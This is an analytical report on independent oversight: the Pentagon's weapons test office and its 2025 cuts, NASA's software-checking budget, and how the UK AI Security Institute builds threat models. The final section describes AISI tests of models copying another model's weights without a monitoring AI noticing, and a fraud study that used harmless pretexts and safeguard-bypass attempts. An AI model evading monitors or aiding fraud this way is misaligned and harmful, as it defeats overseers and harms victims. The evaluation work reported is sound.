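| Effect of the office's oversight | Weapons, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| More realistic tests | 9 |
| More testing | 8 |
| Better collection or analysis of data | 7 |
| Further operational testing, later on | 6 |
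| The office reached a different conclusion from the service | 5 |

The auditors chose the 13 to cover a range of services and stages of development, so the numbers don't show how often the office makes a difference across all weapons. There was also no comparison group of similar weapons that the office had left alone. The table could also understate the office's influence, since some of the weapons had not finished testing and nobody can count the tests that a service improved because it expected an objection.

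The office's scrutiny sometimes helped the weapon. It insisted that the Army test its new Apache Longbow helicopter alongside the older model. The Longbow scored 300 kills and had no friendly-fire incidents, while the older model scored 75 kills and had 34 friendly-fire incidents. The office's analysis also showed that in more than half of the engagements, crews took cover immediately after detecting a target, a way of firing that the Army had barely considered and did not mention in its test report.

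Neither this review nor GAO's 2015 review counted how many weapons the office had judged effective and suitable. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because it would not separate weapons that passed only after the office had forced a redesign from weapons that never had a fault.

For its 2015 review, GAO asked the services which programs had had significant disputes with the office, and they named 42 out of 454. GAO examined ten of the worst cases and found that the office had "valid and substantive" concerns in every one. Because the services chose the 42, the list probably includes the cases that annoyed them most, which makes the finding that the office's concerns were valid more convincing. The list also leaves out any program that gave in without a significant dispute.

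### The missile that stayed in its tube

The Javelin is an anti-tank missile that one soldier can fire from the shoulder. After its first operational test in 1993, the Army reported that it was suitable for combat. The test office disagreed. It excluded earlier reliability data because they had been collected under unrealistic conditions, and without them the launch unit, which the gunner uses to aim and fire, fell short of its reliability standard.

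By 1997 the Army had made more than 50 changes to the missile's design, and it argued that passing technical tests was enough to show that the missile was still fit for combat. It did not plan another operational test until 1998, more than a year after full-rate production was due to start. The Pentagon's test office insisted on testing the missile before full-rate production, and the Army's own test agency also wanted more operational testing.

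The office required soldiers to carry Javelin missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube when the gunner pulled the trigger, because of a badly designed external restraining pin and wiring harness, which the Army then redesigned. While planning the tests, the office also noticed that the Army had no written tactics for the Javelin, so the Army wrote some.

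The office had suspected that field handling might affect reliability, but it didn't need to guess which part would fail. A test that fired missiles straight from storage would probably have missed the fault. The Army might still have found the fault in 1998, but by then it would have been building the missile at full rate for over a year.

### Three weapons the Pentagon bought anyway

GAO's 1997 review describes three weapons that went into full-rate production even though the office had reported that they had not been shown to be both effective and suitable. The three weapons had quite different outcomes.

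In tests of the M1A2 tank in 1993, the turret and main gun moved on their own, the heavy machine gun went off by accident, and hot surfaces burned the crew. The office called the tank unreliable and unsafe, while the Army's testers considered it suitable. The Pentagon approved full-rate production over the office's objections. But the Secretary of Defense's letter accompanying the office's report to Congress required another round of testing, which the Army had said was unnecessary. In 1995 the turret was still moving by itself, and the testers stopped until the Army had redesigned more of the tank. When they resumed in July 1996, the safety problems were gone.

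The office's finding on the C-17 transport aircraft changed how the Army used it. The Air Force wanted to test a large parachute drop after the production decision, but the office insisted on doing it before. The test showed that the wake of aircraft flying close together could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse, which could kill paratroopers. The Pentagon still bought the aircraft at full rate. By 1997 the Army had still not approved mass drops from C-17s in close formation. The aircraft had to fly five and a half minutes apart, so dropping a brigade took two and a half hours instead of the roughly 30 minutes the Army wanted.

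Joint STARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground, had met only 18 of its 71 performance criteria, and the other 53 needed more testing. The Air Force rated it "suitable with deficiencies", but the test office rated it unsuitable as tested. They had also argued about what to record when hills blocked the radar's view. The Air Force wanted to write "nothing significant to report", although the crew could not see anything.

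The Pentagon approved full-rate production and ordered more tests, but did not require the test office to approve the plan for them. The Air Force gave the office too little time to review its test plans for the C-17 and Joint STARS. GAO recommended that the office approve such tests and report to Congress on whether they had resolved the problems. The Pentagon only partly agreed, saying that the annual report already covered the results.

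### Arguments about what counts as realistic

In 2015 the Navy and the office disagreed about how to test the defences of a new version of the Arleigh Burke destroyer. The Navy's unmanned ship for close-range tests had a different combat system and launchers from the new destroyer. The office wanted the Navy to fit the test ship with the new combat system and radar, and rejected the master test plans for both systems because they didn't include this.

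The Navy proposed combining several kinds of evidence:

- firing at selected targets from a destroyer with its crew aboard
- a limited number of interceptions by the existing unmanned ship
- tests at sites on land
- a computer simulation, drawing on all of these, that would cost about $87 million over five years

Safety rules would keep target drones well away from the crewed ship, so the office argued that the Navy would have no close-range data for checking the simulation. Earlier tests on the unmanned ship had found faults that tests on crewed ships could not have revealed. Refitting the unmanned ship would cost between $320 million and $470 million. The office estimated that the Navy could recover about $230 million by installing the equipment on a later destroyer.

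Both sides accepted that the ship needed testing. The Navy thought its approach struck a better balance between cost and risk. That depended on how reliable the simulation was at close range, which was hard to know without close-range tests. GAO thought the office's concerns were valid. When it published its review in June 2015, the dispute was unresolved and the Deputy Secretary of Defense was due to decide.

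The office and the Army disagreed about the threats that the Paladin howitzer, an artillery gun that drives itself on tracks, would face. In 2011 the office noticed that the Army's requirements included threats that the howitzer's armour would not stop. Instead of adding armour, the Army rewrote its plans so that the howitzer would travel only on routes already cleared of roadside bombs. The office argued from recent combat experience that crews would meet bombs anyway. The Pentagon's head of purchasing sided with the office and told the Army to develop armour for the underside. Five sets would cost an estimated $1.6 million.

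The Army had changed its description of the danger to match what the howitzer could survive. A reviewer who only compared it with the revised requirements would have found that it met them. The office objected because it had independent information about where howitzers go.

Sometimes the test office and a weapons program agreed about the threat but disagreed about who should pay to reproduce it in tests. In 2012 the office warned that the Pentagon's test ranges could not reproduce the air defences that the F-35 fighter would face. The F-35 program accepted that it should test against current threats but didn't want to pay for new equipment at the ranges. A study for the Secretary of Defense supported the office's position, and the Secretary provided about $491 million from outside the program's budget.

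### Does the office slow weapons down?

Complaints that the office slows the Pentagon down long predate the 2025 cuts. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel accused it of unnecessary oversight and of demanding too much detail. Opponents in Congress tried to abolish it in the defence bill for fiscal year 1996, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* In a May 2025 memo, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected how quickly the Pentagon could field weapons, Military Times reported. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

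The office had answered the charge of delay in DOT&amp;E's *FY 2014 Annual Report*. Michael Gilmore, its director at the time, argued that fixing faults delays a program and that testing only reveals them. His staff examined 115 programs that were at least six months late and had reached a full-rate production decision after 2000. Most were late for more than one reason:

| Reason that contributed to the delay | Programs, out of 115 |
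|---|---|
| Testing found a fault that the program had to fix | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management problems | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software, integration or quality problems | 61 |
| A large rise in unit cost | 34 |
| Problems in carrying out the tests | 26 |

None of the 26 programs that had trouble carrying out tests was late for that reason alone. In 17 of the 87 programs with faults, only the operational tests found the faults.

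The office was judging its own record, and its categories worked in its favor. "Problems in carrying out the tests" meant problems such as missing equipment or failed instruments. An eight-month wait for the office to approve a plan would not clearly fit any category. The study also left out programs that finished on time, so it can't show whether testing makes delays more likely.

The report also overstated one result when it said that faults found in testing "significantly affect" how long a delay lasts. The office tested this with p-values, which give the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if there were none, and regarded values below 0.10 as the clearest sign of a real link. Manufacturing, software and integration problems had a p-value of 0.001, but faults found in operational tests had a p-value of 0.11, and those found in engineering tests had one above 0.30. The counts support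 Gilmore's main point better than the p-values do.

The best evidence from outside the office also suggests that testers seldom cause large costs or delays. An assessment that the Pentagon's purchasing chief commissioned in 2011 found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, cost or delay. Only three of the ten disputes that GAO examined in 2015 had large effects on cost or schedule. In one of the three, the office wanted to set off an explosive charge underwater near the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford before its first deployment, to see whether its equipment would survive the shock. This could have delayed deployment by one to six months. By the office's own calculation, operational testing adds about 1 per cent on average to the cost of buying a weapon, though that can still be a lot of money for a program in the year it has to pay.

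Service officials had some reasonable complaints. They told GAO that the office's junior staff sometimes agreed to a plan that senior staff then rejected. The office's only objective is to test how well a weapon performs, whereas program managers also have to consider cost and schedule. For the weapons GAO studied in 1997, the office consistently asked for more testing. It has little reason to ask for less, since it doesn't pay for delays or have to go without the weapon.

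The office had reasons for its demands, however. The Army planned to have soldiers lay and pick up a new assault bridge 36 times in its main operational test. The office's statisticians calculated that the test needed at least 65 repetitions, and the Army agreed to 66.

In five of the 13 cases in the 1997 review, the office and the services drew different conclusions from the same data, and the office's conclusion was often less favourable. This counts against the argument in Hegseth's memo that the office is redundant. Analysts can also disagree about how to combine test results. Suppose a helicopter's targeting system hits 19 boats out of 20 by day and 5 out of 10 at night. Its overall score is 80 per cent, even though it misses half its targets at night. Gilmore described a Navy system that seemed to meet its requirements on average but failed them badly in one set of conditions. He said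 nobody would have noticed if the office had not pushed for a more detailed analysis.

William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force's own test centre might not have the clout to get problems fixed. The Air Force's test commander criticised the Pentagon test office in 1997, but told GAO that the services benefited from the office's ability to report to Congress.

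Some delay may come from testing late, after the design has settled. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in planning a purchase from the start and test in repeated cycles. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and disagreed with one. Six months later GAO reported that Hegseth's reorganisation had streamlined some of the test office's processes but reduced its capacity to oversee testing.

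### Publication

After testing, the office can influence a purchase mainly by reporting its findings. LaPlante called it "the hammer" because the press covers its annual report and Congress pays attention. For example, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reported that tests of the Army's Dark Eagle missile had not produced enough data to show whether it would work in combat.

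It is hard to tell how much publication achieves by itself. The Army fixed the Javelin and added the howitzer's armour after arguments inside the Pentagon, and publicity may have had little to do with either change. But a service may give way in private because it expects the office to publish. The officials GAO interviewed in 1997 attributed the office's influence to its independence, including its right to report to Congress.

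The director's unclassified annual report to Congress must also be free of controls on who may see it. According to POGO, a second law requires the Pentagon to post reports of this kind on a public website. These rules matter because the Pentagon can restrict information that isn't classified by marking it "controlled unclassified information".

The Pentagon has tried before to limit access to the test office's reports. For some years after the attacks of September 2001, it kept them off its public website, though anyone could still get a printed copy. Thomas Christie, the office's director from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online. In 2021, under President Biden, the office moved to mark its reports as controlled information, but abandoned the effort after a public backlash,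 according to Responsible Statecraft.

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says that director Amy Henninger ordered the removal. The reports were moved to a network that requires a military identity card, issued only after an FBI background check. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American weapons.

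This argument has some merit, because the reports describe faults in many weapons over many years, and an enemy could learn more from all of them together than from any one. But as Christie had pointed out, the director could put sensitive details in a classified version. Foreign intelligence services have also had up to 25 years to download the old reports, so removing them mostly limits the public's access.

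The removal was also incomplete, since on 17 August many of the files were still available to anyone who knew their web addresses, and POGO collected them in its own archive. Congress still receives the reports, but journalists and voters would no longer be able to compare what its members knew with what they funded.

In July 2026, the Pentagon also refused to let GAO publish its annual review of the F-35, ruling that the whole report was controlled information. According to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026), that had not happened in two decades of F-35 reviews.

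Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth in a 12 August letter what analysis supported removing the test office's reports and when the office would put them back. They wanted answers by 26 August, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Pentagon does not seem to have replied publicly. An official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether future annual reports would be public.

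## Who pays, and who can cut the budget

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the removal of most of the staff of the Pentagon's test office, which needs analysts to find a weapon's faults before it can report them. The same month, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NASA program's budget by about two-thirds. The staff cut and the proposed budget cut came from people in charge of both the checkers and the projects they checked, not from the projects themselves.

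Financial independence, as NASA defines it, prevents the developer from controlling the checker's funding. But whoever sets the budget of the organization that pays the checker can still eliminate the checker, and may be glad to if the system being checked was their idea.

### A budget line and a building

The NASA program has its own line in the agency's budget, and NASA's safety office administers it, so a project manager who dislikes a finding can't withhold the money. The amount doesn't rise with the number of missions that need checking, which is why NASA could fund only 13 of 17 eligible projects in fiscal year 2014. The program spent $37.5 million in fiscal year 2013, but only $25.2 million of that paid for analysis, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. The rest went to facilities and running the program.

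Part of the overhead came from how Congress set up the Fairmont facility. Under the original grant, West Virginia University's research corporation would own the building and pay to run it. In June 1993, with construction under way, a university official wrote to two of the state's members of Congress, Senator Robert Byrd and Representative Alan Mollohan, asking them to help get NASA to cover the running costs. NASA agreed the next month. The auditors found that NASA had no legal obligation to pay. They couldn't determine whether either man had acted on the letter, so only the timing suggests that they did.

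Over the next 20 years NASA paid the corporation about $82.8 million to run a building that had cost $12 million and that NASA did not own. In 2010 it spent $993,000 on a new roof, including $145,000 for a roofing consultant. In 2013 it paid $3.41 million to run the building, where about 47 of the program's staff worked, and $556,128 to rent two floors next door for about 144 contractors. The $3.41 million also covered services such as a mailroom and phones, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Even so, the auditors thought NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years, and NASA agreed to study the alternatives.

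These fixed costs matter most when the budget shrinks. In 2014 NASA expected to request only $31 million a year for the program from 2015 to 2018. Facilities and operations would still have cost about $13 million, so spending on analysis would have fallen from $25.5 million to $18 million. For 2014, Congress had required by law that the program get "not less than" $39.1 million.

The program's funding recovered to $43.3 million in 2024, about 9 per cent more than in 2011, but consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period.

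NASA's software-checking program employs people in West Virginia, so the state's members of Congress have a reason to defend it whatever its analysts find. This makes them dependable allies but gives them little reason to object when money goes to the building instead of the analysis.

### The request for 2026

The cut that NASA proposed for fiscal year 2026 was much larger than any before it. Beard, in *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*, an article in West Virginia's *Dominion Post*, gives the program's money by account:

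| NASA account | 2024, $ million | 2026 request, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, Security and Mission Services | 39.2 | 9.9 |
| Exploration | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Space Operations | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Science | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 43.3 | 13.8 |

This would have been a cut of 68 per cent. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) proposes cutting the agency's whole budget by 24 per cent, from $24.9 billion to $18.8 billion, so the program would have lost a much larger share of its funding than the agency overall. Its parent budget line, which pays for several of NASA's internal safety and engineering checks, would have fallen by nearly as large a percentage as the program, from $196.1 million to $69.6 million.

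NASA described the change as a way to consolidate those checks. Beard asked how many people would lose their jobs and what work would stop. NASA did not say, but answered that the money would "help sustain IV&V's missions at lower cost" (*NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*). The $9.9 million was for checking the software of NASA's Moon and Mars programs.

That probably could not have worked without closing much of the facility. If facilities and operations still cost about $13 million a year, as NASA had projected for 2018, a budget of $13.8 million would have left less than $1 million for analysis. NASA said it would restructure the program, so it may have planned to give up office space or staff. The rules on which missions need the analysis would have stayed the same, so more missions would have had to pay for it themselves or get waivers.

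The request would also have raised the share of the program's money that came from the accounts that fund NASA's missions (exploration, space operations and science), from about 9 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent. NASA added that the program would work with the mission directorates to adjust the allocations. An account covers many projects, so no single manager would have been paying his own checker. But the program would have depended more on the divisions whose missions it examines.

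### What Congress did with the request

Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who helped name the Fairmont facility after the NASA mathematician Katherine Johnson in 2019, told NASA and Senate appropriators that she would oppose any cut affecting its workforce or mission. Representative Riley Moore promised to use his seat on the House Appropriations Committee to fight for the facility.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* rejected "the proposed reduction" to the program, citing expected growth in human spaceflight. Congress also rejected the administration's wider cuts to NASA. The final bill passed by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, and the President signed it on 23 January 2026. The *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations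 Act* adopts the language of the House and Senate committee reports unless its own explanatory statement differs, and the National Academies' *2026 CJS Summary and Hidden Gems* (2026) notes that many parts defaulted to the Senate's version.

Unlike Congress in 2014, the Senate committee did not attach a figure to its rejection. A sentence in a committee report is also weaker than a minimum set in law, because an agency that ignores the sentence risks annoying the committee but does not break the law. NASA's spending plan would show what the program received, but NASA had not released it by 20 April 2026, more than halfway through the fiscal year, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

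A proposed cut can also do damage before Congress votes on it. Democratic staff on the House Science Committee (2026) reported that NASA's leaders had begun to carry out the 2026 budget request in advance. One example comes from Goddard Space Flight Center, which oversees the Fairmont program. In September 2025, the lead scientist of AXIS, a proposed X-ray telescope, told Goddard's managers that the mission's position was "simply not viable" because they couldn't describe any plans for the start of the next fiscal year. NASA headquarters rejected the proposal in early 2026. This account is partisan and concerns a different part of Goddard's work, so it doesn't show that the Fairmont program lost anything this way.

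The administration sought to cut NASA again for 2027, requesting $18.8 billion, 23 per cent less than Congress had enacted for 2026. The effect on the program is unclear, but the 2026 request had already projected a further fall in the wider engineering and safety budget that contains it, from $620.3 million to $446.5 million. House appropriators have rejected the deep cuts to NASA as a whole, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. GAO warned that the request still adds to the uncertainty over whether NASA can hire the people it needs. The program relies on experienced analysts, so it is likely to have the same problem.

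### The order of May 2025

The cut to the NASA program was a request, so Congress could refuse it. Hegseth's memo of 27 May 2025 was an order to an office in his own department, and it took effect immediately. It cut the test office to 30 civilian posts and one senior executive. It also ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times (2026). The office sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October.

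Ending the contracts did as much short-term damage as the layoffs. The remaining staff spent about two months without the test data that the Institute for Defense Analyses managed, while trying to cover for departed colleagues. They also lost some of the secure workspace they needed for classified programs.

Accounts of how many posts the office lost differ, and GAO itself is one source of the confusion. Its main figure is that the office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. But its breakdown of authorised civilian posts by unit starts from a much lower total:

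| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Military staff can't explain the 37-post difference between 126 and 89, because GAO left them out of its figures. Vacancies can't explain it either, because 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

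The most likely explanation is that the breakdown leaves out units that the order abolished. The office closed two directorates, one covering networks, space and missile defence, and the other covering strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. If they held the missing 37 posts, each would have been about as large as the land warfare unit, which is plausible. But the breakdown already lists 14 posts in May 2025 for the space and strategic unit, which GAO says the reorganisation created, so it may include some posts from the closed directorates. GAO's published figures don't show whether it does.

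*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025), published in Defense News at the time, gave a third set of numbers, a cut from 94 staff to 46. This is why early coverage described the office as losing about half its people. The 46 included military personnel as well as civilians.

The cut to 30 posts was a loss of 76 per cent if the office started with 126, or 66 per cent if it started with 89. The sources agree that the office was back up to 45 posts by September 2025 and still had 45 in January 2026, which is a little over a third of the higher starting figure and about half of the lower one.

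### What the remaining staff could oversee

The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. GAO found several reasons for the drop. Some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided it no longer needed to oversee some. Only the last of these reasons is likely to reflect a shortage of staff after the layoffs.

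The timing suggests that the order played some part. Albon reported at the end of May 2025 that the list had more than 250 programs, so most of the decline came in the four months between the order and the end of the fiscal year. Senator Warren and Representative Norcross asked Hegseth how much the staff cuts had contributed, and whether the services or defence companies had helped choose which programs to drop.

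The office lost a larger share of its staff than of its programs. Before the order, it had about two programs for each authorised civilian post, assuming it started with 126 posts. With 30 posts and 173 programs, it had nearly six per post, and with 45 posts it now has almost four. These ratios understate the workload because some of the posts are administrative.

The staff who assess individual weapons, known as action officers, told GAO they now had more programs, programs in unfamiliar areas, or both. One of the gaps was in electronic warfare. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. That is a judgment about risk, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. Much of the evidence comes from the action officers, who have an interest in getting more colleagues, though the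 arithmetic supports their account.

The office lost senior posts as well as staff. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of the civil service, and ranked roughly with a two-star general when they dealt with the military's purchasing officials. Action officers now do the deputies' work on top of their own. The Office of Senator Warren quotes GAO's finding that the old rank had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs. The former deputies also gave the office continuity when administrations changed. The director told GAO that he was trying to create more senior posts.

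The cuts most affected work that Congress wanted but had not required by law. The Pentagon buys weapons that it wants to prototype or field quickly through a faster route called the "middle tier". Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programs, but the statute doesn't mention them. In his memo, Hegseth told the office to stop doing anything that the law did not require. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 middle-tier programs, and some of its staff feared that the services would use the route to avoid realistic testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the office to oversee middle-tier programs.

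### The stated reasons and the missile shield

The Pentagon told Senator Warren in August 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting unit, had been involved in the internal review that Hegseth's memo cited. A year later, she and Norcross were still asking for the analysis behind his estimate that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

The layoffs alone can't have saved that much, because the order removed 96 authorised posts and each would have had to cost more than $3 million a year. Nearly all of the saving must therefore have come from contracts and other spending, including on the outside analysts who examined test data. Most of what Hegseth cut was probably the work of overseeing tests, though he said he was cutting "bureaucratic overhead".

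Several people familiar with the decision gave Albon another reason for the order. Shortly before it, the office had put Golden Dome on its oversight list. Golden Dome was the administration's planned shield against missile attacks on the United States, estimated to cost $175 billion over three years. The sources said the listing had frustrated senior leaders and was the final provocation. They also described long-standing tension between the office and the services, and an atmosphere that favoured quick successes.

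These sources were anonymous, and Albon cites no document that supports them. They also did not say that Golden Dome was the only cause, and an order in preparation for months could have come out at the same time by coincidence. Still, the account is plausible. The office had little choice about adding Golden Dome to its list, because the law requires it to oversee programs that cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy. If the sources are right, the leadership cut the office for doing something the law required.

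Golden Dome also shows why giving the test office a budget that the project can't control may not be enough. The manager of an ordinary missile program has no influence over the test office's money, and the Secretary has no special reason to protect that missile from a bad report. Golden Dome was the administration's flagship project, so the officials who wanted it to succeed could also cut the office that would evaluate it.

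### Section 904 and the 2027 budget

Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 904 requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that each year's budget request for the office is "sufficient to enable the Director to fulfill the duties and responsibilities" in the law. It also calls for enough money for support from federally funded research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses.

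Section 904 is a weaker protection than it may sound. It sets no minimum for staff or funding and lets the Secretary judge what is sufficient, and he had already decided that 30 civilians were enough. It also covers only the yearly budget request, so it might not have prevented the 2025 cut, which was ordered in the middle of a fiscal year. The partial recovery to 45 posts came before the act passed, so the act can't have caused it.

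Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting these requirements. The audit did find that the office was short of staff, but it examined staffing and oversight, while section 904 concerns the Pentagon's budget requests. The first full request after the act was for fiscal year 2027.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had GAO carry out the audit. The statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not submitted that report by May 2026. In August the Pentagon was still defending the cuts as a way to save money, according to Air Force Times.

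By then three of the four committees that handle the defence budget had drafted their versions for 2027, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). It is not yet clear whether any of these drafts would restore the test office's funding. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the $300 million that Hegseth expected to save is less than 0.03 per cent of the about $1.07 trillion recommended in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

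It is also unclear how the Pentagon could have known whether its 2027 request was enough. The President sent his budget to Congress in April 2026, but in June the test office was still working out how many people it needed.

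## How far government AI institutes build their own threat models

A NASA project has to give its checkers documents and code, and the director of the Pentagon test office has a legal right to the records he needs. AI companies, by contrast, usually decide for themselves whether to share an unreleased model with a government AI institute. An institute needs that access to run tests, but it could write its own threat model, an account of how AI might cause harm, even if every company refused to cooperate.

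Among government AI institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to building its own threat models, at least in public. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has published little about how it decides what to test for.

### The UK institute

The UK government launched AISI in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit. A year later, *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that AISI had tested 16 models and that it never endorses a model as safe. The paper also reported that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung thought it needed for its power and independence. In autumn 2026, AISI still needed companies' consent to access new models.

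On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, but its work changed less than the new name suggests. In October 2024 its tests covered chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society and AI systems that act without human oversight. Its May 2025 agenda kept all of these and made criminal misuse a separate area.

AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. Two years later it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is far more than the Pentagon test office kept after its 2025 cuts, but well under half the NASA program's workforce in 2014. The institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which by February 2026 had £27 million, some of it from partners, and had chosen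 60 projects to support.

### Who writes its threat models

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes how a threat model should lead to a test. Staff map a pathway to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and identify the AI capability that would make that harm easier to cause. They then set a threshold for that capability and design tests to show whether a model has crossed it. AISI calls the mapping "risk modelling" and argues that test results can't be used to assess risk without it. At the time it had only begun to map the pathways and set the thresholds.

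AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, shows who else takes part:

| Risk | Where the threat model comes from | What AISI has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AISI with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and other security partners | Its approach and many test results |
| Fraud and other crime | AISI with the Home Office, police and national security agencies | A six-stage model of fraud, without the detailed version |
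| Loss of control | AISI, using methods from the nuclear and aviation industries and regular talks with developers | Its methods, and a breakdown of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Left out of the agenda, though the government's defence laboratory is a partner | Some test results and studies of safeguards |

For cyberattacks, AISI and its partners begin with scenarios that could cause significant harm, then work out which skills an AI model would need to contribute and how much expertise the attacker would need to get that help. The developer's list of dangers has no formal role, so this is level-four work on the scale used here. By May 2025 AISI had built more than 80 automated cyber tests on this basis. It also has specialists question models at length, because automated tests can miss what a skilled attacker would get out of a model.

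AISI is less independent of developers when it studies loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. One of its methods, fault tree analysis, starts with a disaster and works backward through the events that could cause it. Another looks for ways that a set of controls could fail to keep a system safe. Both require knowing what the controls are, and AISI learns this partly from the developers, since outsiders can't see how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally. This work falls between levels three and four, because AISI does its own analysis but may adopt the developer's assumptions about how well the controls work.

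AISI identified the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet and wrote 50 tasks to test them. In one, a model has to do a legitimate job while copying out another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without a second AI system noticing.

The agenda leaves out the details of the work on chemical and biological misuse because they are sensitive. Some of the institute's later studies show the kind of pathway it considers. In October 2026 AISI reported testing whether AI coding agents could rebuild a biological research tool from a published paper. If they can, restricting access to the tool might not keep the capability from people the developer has turned away. A review of the developer's access rules could easily miss this, because the agents wouldn't need to break any of them.

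AISI does not appear to have published a rule that its staff must finish their own threat model before reading the developer's. Staff almost certainly know how developers describe the risks, since in September 2024 the institute was already organising a conference for companies on their safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. AISI's publications also do not describe a formal comparison of the two sides' threat models. Developers receive the test findings, but the agenda mentions sharing "risk modelling outputs" only with government partners. AISI therefore does much of the first half of parallel threat modeling, building its own threat model, but with less separation from developers than the method requires. There is little sign that it does the second half, comparing that model with the developer's.

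### One threat model, from harm to conclusion

AISI's study of fraud is a good example because most of the reasoning is public. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) first read developers' model descriptions, research papers and reports on how people use AI, and concluded that criminals would benefit most from advanced reasoning and web search.

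They then divided fraud into six stages, based on the UK's fraud law and an analysis of past incidents:

1. planning
2. gathering information about the target
3. creating a false identity or false documents
4. making contact and deceiving the victim
5. avoiding detection
6. reaching more victims

The researchers considered how AI could help at each stage. Police and policy experts checked the resulting model, but the researchers withheld the detailed version for security reasons.

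The researchers chose three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to make an employee transfer money. For each crime they imagined a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised technical group, which gave nine combinations.

Each test was a conversation of twelve prompts, two for each stage. One version stated the criminal purpose openly, and the other asked for the same information under a harmless pretext. The researchers also tried different ways of getting around the models' safeguards. They ran 1,674 conversations with 14 models, which produced 20,088 responses to grade.

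An AI model graded each response from one to six on two scales. The first measured whether a criminal could use it directly, and the second whether it gave more than an ordinary web search would. Ready-to-use material scored four on the first scale.

On the first scale, 88.5 per cent of responses scored one or two, which meant a refusal or only generic information. On the second, 67.5 per cent did. Only 5.6 per cent of responses contained material a criminal could use at once, but the figure was 22.5 per cent for "uncensored" models, which people had retrained to remove their safeguards. Requests with the harmless pretext got more help than openly criminal ones.

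Mai and colleagues concluded that text-based models gave criminals little practical help. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, went further, concluding that safety training, "not capability level, determines misuse risk". The evidence doesn't quite support that, because a model that refuses gets a score of one however much it knows. A low score therefore can't show whether the model lacked the ability or declined to use it.

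Several features of the study could make AI look less useful to criminals than it is:

- The researchers wrote all the prompts in advance, while a real fraudster would respond to what the model said.
- They tested only text, as AISI acknowledges, though a cloned voice might be the most useful thing AI could give someone impersonating a chief executive.
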